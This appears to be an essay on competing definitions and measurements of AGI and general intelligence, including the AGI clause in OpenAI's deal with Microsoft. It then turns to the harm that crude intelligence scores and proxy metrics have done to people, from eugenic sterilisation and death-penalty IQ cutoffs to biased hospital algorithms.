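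The scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) partly reproduces, runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, a system that outperforms everyone. An "emerging" system is at least about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. Each level applies separately to narrow and general systems, so Deep Blue counts as a "virtuoso" narrow system. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that even the scheme's 2025 update places current general systems only at "emerging".

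*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Morris and colleagues modelled their scheme on the levels used for self-driving cars and offered it as a common language. Morris and colleagues would consider adding requirements about how a system works if researchers learned to inspect its workings. Borsboom and colleagues, who wanted to know what causes a test score, would welcome that change.

The verdict also depends on how many tasks a general system must master. Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile on 12 tasks and the 20th percentile on the other eight. It rates as a virtuoso if it only has to do well on most tasks, but not even as competent if it has to do well on all of them. *Defining AI Agents* cites a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who proposed five levels of generality to replace the choice between narrow and general.

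*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which co-author Kevin McGrew helped to create. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

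Equal weighting is one way to combine the ten ability scores. GPT-5 would score 90 per cent if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, 50 per cent if the three memory abilities counted double, and zero if its weakest ability limited the overall score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a machine unable to retain anything new can still earn points for speed, as if speed could make up for that inability.

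Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warn that a model with 90 per cent overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. The comparison suggests multiplying the scores, as process overlap theory does with the steps of a puzzle, but Hendrycks and colleagues add them. They sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores instead of only the total.

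*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds an advantage in this definition because psychologists fixed the list of abilities beforehand, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a model fails. But the definition doesn't require a system to handle novel conditions, and it leaves unclear whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted. A deeper difficulty is that psychologists grouped human abilities by how scores vary between people, and machines need not vary in the same way. A person's score on a digit-span test is evidence about their working memory, but a program can store a million digits without being able to follow an argument.

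This definition gives researchers a clearer list of things to fix than the others do. Someone who wants to raise GPT-5's score would work on long-term memory before mathematics, where the model already has full marks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has since taken a similar approach, building on the levels scheme with a list of human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

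| Definition | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reward across all environments | No exact score possible for any machine | 2007 |
| Efficient learning, as tested by ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5: 0.43%. GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Spring and September 2026 |
| Levels compared with skilled adults | "Emerging" AGI, not yet "competent" | 2023, unchanged in 2025 |
| Ten human abilities | GPT-4: 27%. GPT-5: 57% | October 2025 |

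GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, while GPT-5.5, a later and stronger model, scored less than half a per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The two results are compatible, because a model with broad knowledge can earn full marks for mathematics and still be unable to work out an unfamiliar game. Astra does very well on ARC-AGI-3, but we don't know how it would score for long-term memory, because the definition's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

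### A general factor among models

Most definitions of AGI treat generality as having many abilities. Krakauer points out that in psychometrics, general intelligence instead refers to correlations between abilities. He reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) examined 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, slightly more than is typical for people. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless concluded that the benchmarks measured achievement, which resembles acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

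Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variation, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among those 19.

Release date explains part of this factor, because newer models do better on nearly everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component then still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, so release date does not explain all of the factor.

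Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variation fell as laboratories began to build models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and for 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. In his own check with shuffled scores, chance alone produced a first component of 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty even with seven models, and it would do so more often with four. He acknowledges that he couldn't test the later figure statistically.

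Two other results that Krakauer reads as signs of growing specialisation are weaker evidence than they look. Adding one new model, DeepSeek V3, to the data turned the direction of the general factor by 6.4 degrees, which he calls "the great rotation". The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the factor's weights hardly changed. He also removed the general factor from the five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another.

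Removing the general factor would by itself produce an average correlation close to −1/4 between the five benchmarks. They have nearly equal weights in that factor, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. When five scores with equal variation always add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −1/4. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science still correlated 0.59 with each other, which suggests that they share something beyond the general factor.

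Another reason for caution is that developers train their models on much of the same internet text and copy one another's methods. Many models are also variants of the same original, so the 591 models may provide far fewer independent cases. A larger training budget can improve a model's law, chemistry and French at once, which would make the scores correlate even if the model learned each subject separately.

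A general factor across models is different from a general ability within one model. Five companies might each sell a package of two unrelated programs, one for algebra and one for French. If richer companies make better versions of both, scores in the two subjects will correlate strongly across the packages, even though no program does both. Conversely, if every company sells a copy of the same versatile model, scores will differ only by chance, so no factor will appear.

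To find out whether a model has an ability shared across subjects, researchers would have to change it. For example, they could train it only on algebra and see whether its chemistry improves. Psychologists can't answer this question about people from test scores alone either, but AI developers can run such experiments much more easily.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some researchers already use a single number to track AI systems. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average would not work, because few models take all the same tests, and newer models tend to take harder ones. The index therefore estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. It uses a curve like the one developers use to learn a reward from people's choices:

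expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose s is 1 for two tests, and one model scores 70 per cent on the easier test and 30 per cent on the harder. The formula then puts the tests' difficulties 1.69 units apart. A second model takes only the easier test and scores 90 per cent, which places it 2.20 units above that test's difficulty. A third takes only the harder test and scores 70 per cent, which places it 2.54 units above the easier test's difficulty, so it ranks higher than the second model despite its lower percentage.

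Scores on Epoch's index rise from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and in September Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167. Allowing for the margin of error, Claude Fable 5 scores between 159.3 and 165.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro between 159.0 and 164.9, so the scores don't reliably show which is better.

This method solves the problem that a single benchmark stops being useful once most new models get nearly everything right. But it assumes that one dimension is enough. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at law receives one number, which depends on how many programming and law benchmarks Epoch includes. The index also has no point that marks AGI. It can show that Astra is ahead of GPT-4, but deciding whether Astra is generally intelligent still requires a definition.

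### Forecasts of different things

Todd reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Huang said in September that AGI had already arrived. Hassabis and Huang may agree about everything current models can do and still disagree about whether those models are AGI.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when two versions of AGI will arrive. In July 2026 they expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second must meet stricter requirements, including being able to assemble a model car. About 1,800 people answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The two groups were not identical, but the stricter requirements probably explain most of the four-year gap.

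The Forecasting Research Institute uses a still more demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In June 2026, its median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Definitions cannot explain the whole difference from Metaculus, because the institute asked different people and its definition requires no robot. To measure the effect of the definition alone, someone would have to randomly assign several definitions within the same group of forecasters.

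### The definition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a definition of AGI also determined who could sell some of the world's most valuable AI systems. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft stood to lose rights to the company's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies tried to make that condition workable.

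In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, according to documents The Information later reported. Profit is far easier to check than intelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions too. The profit figure suited a contract about dividing returns between investors, but it would be a poor definition for studying machines.

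In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came first. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that nobody outside knew what criteria the panel would use or who would sit on it. A panel can settle a dispute between two companies without publishing its definition of intelligence.

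The agreement no longer appears to define AGI, as the new terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April do not mention it. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) said in July that the companies had revised their deal "again", but Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in April.

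### Whether AGI should be the goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should stop using AGI as its guiding goal because the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different machines. They also argue that the term encourages bad science, because researchers cannot properly test claims about a vague goal, and that it makes a choice about values look purely technical.

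Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of luck or financial incentives rather than the goal's merits. They use the term "generality debt" for what happens when developers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will be general. They also argue that the focus on AGI gives people from other disciplines and affected communities little say. They want researchers to choose specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more people in the choice. For example, a hospital could ask for a system that misses fewer fractures and test it by counting its misses.

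The conflicting verdicts on current models support the complaint that researchers disagree about what AGI is. Defenders of the goal can reply that vagueness calls for a better definition, which Hendrycks and colleagues set out to provide. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* argues that policymakers need sound measurements to govern advanced AI. A more precise definition answers the objection that nobody can test claims about AGI, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over what AGI is, since each new definition adds another candidate.

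Narrower definitions may also be more useful to policymakers. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that could engineer a pandemic, AI that could attack critical infrastructure and AI that could carry out AI research without people. They note that some of these dangerous systems could arrive before AGI. A government that waited for a high AGI score could therefore act too late.

Dhar and colleagues would drop the word "intelligence" but keep generality, which they define as average performance over a range of tasks. This definition avoids any claim about a single ability inside the machine. Someone still has to choose and weight the tasks, just as Legg and Hutter had to weight their environments.

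Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide where a model fails, so they also measure how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty, and treat a smaller spread as greater generality. On that measure alone, a model that solves every problem up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that solves every problem up to difficulty 10. The measure shows how predictably a model fails, but it is useful only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

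A broad goal can also have practical advantages, because it gives researchers a reason to look for methods that work on many problems. A method that seems useless for one task may turn out to matter for others. Legg and Hutter's definition encouraged work on learners that start with no knowledge of any particular game. Researchers could pursue such methods without calling the goal AGI, though a memorable name may help attract money and talent.

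Commercial demand limits the effect of changing the goal. A company can earn more from one model that writes code, answers customers and summarises contracts than from a model that does only one of these, so it has reason to build general systems whatever researchers call them. OpenAI and Microsoft took AGI out of their contract in April, and OpenAI began releasing its most capable general model about four months later. OpenAI kept AGI in its charter, so this is an imperfect test of what happens when a developer gives up the goal, but it suggests that the contract's definition of AGI mattered more for dividing the profits than for deciding what to build.

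## What simplified definitions cost the people they are applied to

OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite a definition of AGI that no longer suited them. People whom an institution sorts by a score usually cannot change the definition behind it, yet a definition chosen for convenience can determine where they live, whether they get medical care, or whether the state may execute them.

### A mental age in place of a life

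Before intelligence tests, British doctors had defined a "feeble-minded" person as someone who, because of a mental defect from birth or an early age, could not compete on equal terms with others or manage his affairs with ordinary prudence. Terman thought "ordinary prudence" was too vague and preferred a cutoff on the test, which for adults was a mental age of about 11. Because he took 16 as the normal adult level, this corresponds to an IQ of just under 69 (11 ÷ 16 × 100). He knew that some people with low scores managed well, since success in life also depends on temperament and character. But with the cutoff, an examiner could reach a diagnosis in an hour without asking how the person lived.

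The number of people labelled feeble-minded depended heavily on the mental age chosen as the cutoff. In 1921 the psychologists who had tested army recruits calculated that the label would apply to 47 per cent of white draftees if it covered everyone with a mental age below 13. Most of these men had been supporting themselves before the war.

Akbay lists institutionalisation and forced sterilisation among the uses of the tests in the United States. The best-known case is that of Carrie Buck, whose foster parents had her committed to a Virginia institution in 1924, when she was 17 and had just had a child. She scored a mental age of nine on the Stanford-Binet. Virginia chose her to test its new sterilisation law, and the Supreme Court upheld it eight to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that she had done normal work at school until her foster parents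 took her out. She said their nephew had raped her, which would explain why they wanted her gone. Her daughter, whom a social worker had judged "not quite normal" as a baby, made the honour roll before she died at eight.

American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. The demand for sterilisation preceded the tests, as Indiana passed the first law in 1907, before American psychologists had begun to use Binet's intelligence scale. In Carrie Buck's case, the state could present her test score in court, when evidence about her schooling would have supported the opposite conclusion.

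### The dispute over the 1924 immigration law

In 1923, the psychologist Carl Brigham used the army's intelligence test results to argue that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were less intelligent. The Immigration Act of 1924 set quotas that sharply reduced arrivals from those regions. Akbay counts the act among the abuses of IQ testing, and Gould also thought the army data had influenced it.

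Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein disputed this in *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983). They found that the act does not mention intelligence tests, and that the subject came up only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, when a speaker criticised the tests. Steven Gelb and colleagues replied in 1986 that the search was too narrow, because supporters of eugenics had influenced Congress in other ways. One supporter, Harry Laughlin, had advised the House immigration committee.

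Congress had already passed the first national quotas on immigration in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. Many members wanted to restrict immigration for economic or openly racial reasons. The tests probably made the policy more respectable, but it would probably have passed without them. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930, but the quotas remained in force.

### A score of 71

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court referred to a medical definition with three parts: well below average intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before 18. The Court left the states to work out how to apply the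 ban.

Florida required an IQ score of 70 or below before it would consider any other evidence of intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall, whose case the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), had scored 71. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and one of his former lawyers said he couldn't really understand anything Hall said. Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, scoring from 60 to 80, but the sentencing court had excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons.

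The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's score and their "true" score, the average they would get over many independent tests. If it is 2.5 points and errors follow a normal curve, about 68 per cent of scores fall within one standard error of the true score and about 95 per cent within two. For a score of 71, this gives

- 71 ± 2.5, or 68.5 to 73.5, as the 68 per cent range
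- 71 ± 5, or 66 to 76, as the 95 per cent range.

Florida's limit of 70 is 0.4 standard errors below the score, so if nothing else is known about the person, the chance that the true score is 70 or lower is about one in three. A prisoner in Hall's position could have a true score within the protected range, but Florida's rule stopped him from presenting evidence that might have shown this.

The Court struck down the rule 5–4, saying that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." States may still use a limit of 70, but they must allow for measurement error. If the error range around a prisoner's score reaches 70, he must be able to present evidence about how he copes with daily life. This partly restores the older definition that Terman had found too vague.

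### Five scores for one man

*Hall* did not explain how to combine several scores. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) was supposed to settle this. Joseph Clifton Smith was sentenced to death in Alabama for beating a man to death during a robbery in 1997. Alabama defines intellectual disability as requiring an IQ of 70 or below, and Smith had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Several ways of reducing these to one number came up in the case:

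| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the error range for the lowest score | 69 |
| Lowest score | 72 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

A sixth method, the composite score, takes into account that doing badly on five different tests is rarer than doing badly on one. The tester adds up the distances from 100, which for Smith come to 127 points, and divides by √(n + n(n − 1)r), where n is the number of tests and r is the correlation between them. If every pair of tests correlates 0.85, the composite is 100 − 127 ÷ √22, or 72.9, which is lower than the average. If each test has a standard error of 3 and the errors are independent, the 95 per cent range is about 70.1 to 75.8. If the correlation is 0.80, the composite is 72.3 and the range starts at 69.4. Under a rule that rejects a claim when the whole range lies above 70, Smith's life could depend on whether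 an expert puts the correlation at 0.80 or 0.85.

Alabama's courts rejected Smith's claim, so he took it to a federal district court. The judge used none of these formulas. She called it a close case. After looking at Smith's school records and hearing from his family and three experts, she concluded that he was intellectually disabled. The state's expert disagreed, partly because Smith's uneven results within one test looked to the expert more like a learning disability.

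On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner’s life* (2026) reported that the dismissal effectively spared him. The Court did not announce a vote, but The New Republic inferred a 5–4 split from the separate opinions.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Hamm v. Smith* argued that lower courts need workable rules. He would have accepted a composite, a median or an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster, but not a decision based on the bottom of the error range for the lowest score. He was right to reject the last method, because values at the end of an error range are less likely than those near the middle, and a person who takes more tests has more chances to get one low score. He also worried that, without clearer rules,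 a defendant's life would depend on which expert a judge believed.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that no party had proposed a single required formula, and that none of the experts had used the methods Alabama now favoured. One of Alito's own methods also relies on an expert's judgment. The two justices even disagreed about the direction of the errors. Alito cited research indicating that higher scores are more accurate, because anxiety or lack of sleep can lower a score. Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that someone whose scores are all near the limit may have a true score below all of them. The association attributed this to regression to the mean, but that would ordinarily move the estimate up towards 100. A composite can, however, be lower than most of the scores that go into it.

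A uniform formula would treat prisoners with the same IQ scores alike, which matters when the penalty is death. But it would ignore differences in how they live, which are part of the medical definition. Courts will have to consider whether to use such a formula again, because 27 states have the death penalty and, according to the ABA Journal, many capital defendants have borderline scores.

### Medical need defined as cost

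Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. To choose these patients, some used a commercial algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the algorithm's results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

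The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors may both contribute to the lower spending. Because the algorithm treated low costs as a sign of good health, it underestimated the needs of Black patients who went without treatment.

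Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring 3 per cent when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In a separate calculation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The first comparison is the better measure of the effect of the choice of definition, although the 46.5 per cent figure is often quoted.

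Cost had some merits as a target. Hospitals record it for every patient, sick people tend to cost more, and one purpose of the programme was to save money. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured gap in illness by 84 per cent. A federal rule issued in 2024 gave health providers that receive federal money until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

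A better target is harder to find when nobody has recorded what matters. In June 2025 *MIT Technology Review* and its reporting partners described Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained the model on the results of past investigations, so it learned what investigators had found among the people they chose to look at. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the data, and in 2023 the city tested the model on real applications before deciding whether to rely on it. In that trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

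### Whether the values can be removed

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that value judgments are built into both IQ tests and machine-learning benchmarks, and that designers can state these judgments but not remove them. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and praises, like "healthy" or "open-minded." Anyone who decides which abilities count as intelligence also has to decide which abilities are worth having.

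They find values in three kinds of decision. The first is the choice of tasks. To build a computer vision benchmark around naming objects, as in ImageNet, someone must decide which labels are appropriate, which is contentious when the label is a person's gender. The second is the choice of evidence. Psychologists defend IQ by showing that it predicts school marks, health and occupation, which count as evidence because people care about them. How much evidence to demand also depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a score that is good enough for assigning a child to a reading group may not be good enough for deciding whether someone can be executed. The third is how people use a measure once they adopt it. If a school gives more resources to children with high scores, those children may do better later partly because of the resources, and the test will seem to have predicted their success.

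Some psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by studying only g, which is defined statistically. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this doesn't help research on narrower abilities, and that statistics cannot establish whether g is important enough to act on. They prefer the approach of HELM, a set of language-model tests whose developers explain why they chose each use case, report several measures and list what the tests leave out.

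This argument is persuasive about the choice of what to measure, but it does not turn the results into matters of opinion. The hospital algorithm did predict cost accurately, but its accuracy could not settle whether cost should decide who gets a nurse, which is a question of values. Stating the values also leaves open who gets to choose them. Branford and Kraft give the example of Perspective, an automated service whose score many developers have come to accept as the standard for what counts as toxic language, despite its known biases. People whose ordinary speech the service misjudges had no part in that decision.

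### When a uniform test is fairer

The alternative to a crude score is often someone's unaided judgment, which also reflects values and may be harder to inspect. In *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education*, David Card and Laura Giuliano (2016) studied a large Florida school district. Until 2005, children entered its gifted classes only if a parent or teacher first referred them for an IQ test. The district then began giving all second-graders a short non-verbal test and sent high scorers for the full IQ test.

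Under the district's screening, the standard for admission stayed the same, but the share of children who met it rose by about 180 per cent among disadvantaged children, about 130 per cent among Hispanic children and about 80 per cent among Black children. These children could already have qualified before the screening, but the adults around them had not noticed. When the district suspended the screening after budget cuts, the old gaps returned.

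Joshua Hyman's *ACT for All* (2017) examined Michigan's decision to make every pupil take a college entrance test. For every ten poor pupils who had scored well enough for college when the test was voluntary, he found another five who would have done so but had not taken it. The move to optional tests that Akbay describes therefore calls for caution, because the pupils who skip the test may include some it would have helped.

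These findings do not justify Terman's use of the score. The Florida district used it to find children whom adults had missed, and a child who scored badly lost nothing he already had. Carrie Buck's score helped Virginia override better evidence about her and sterilize her, which she could not undo. The district's rules also contained a value judgment. Most children needed an IQ of 130 to enter the gifted programme, but children who were poor or still learning English needed only 116. Parents could read both numbers and argue about them, which they could not do with a teacher's private impression of who was bright.
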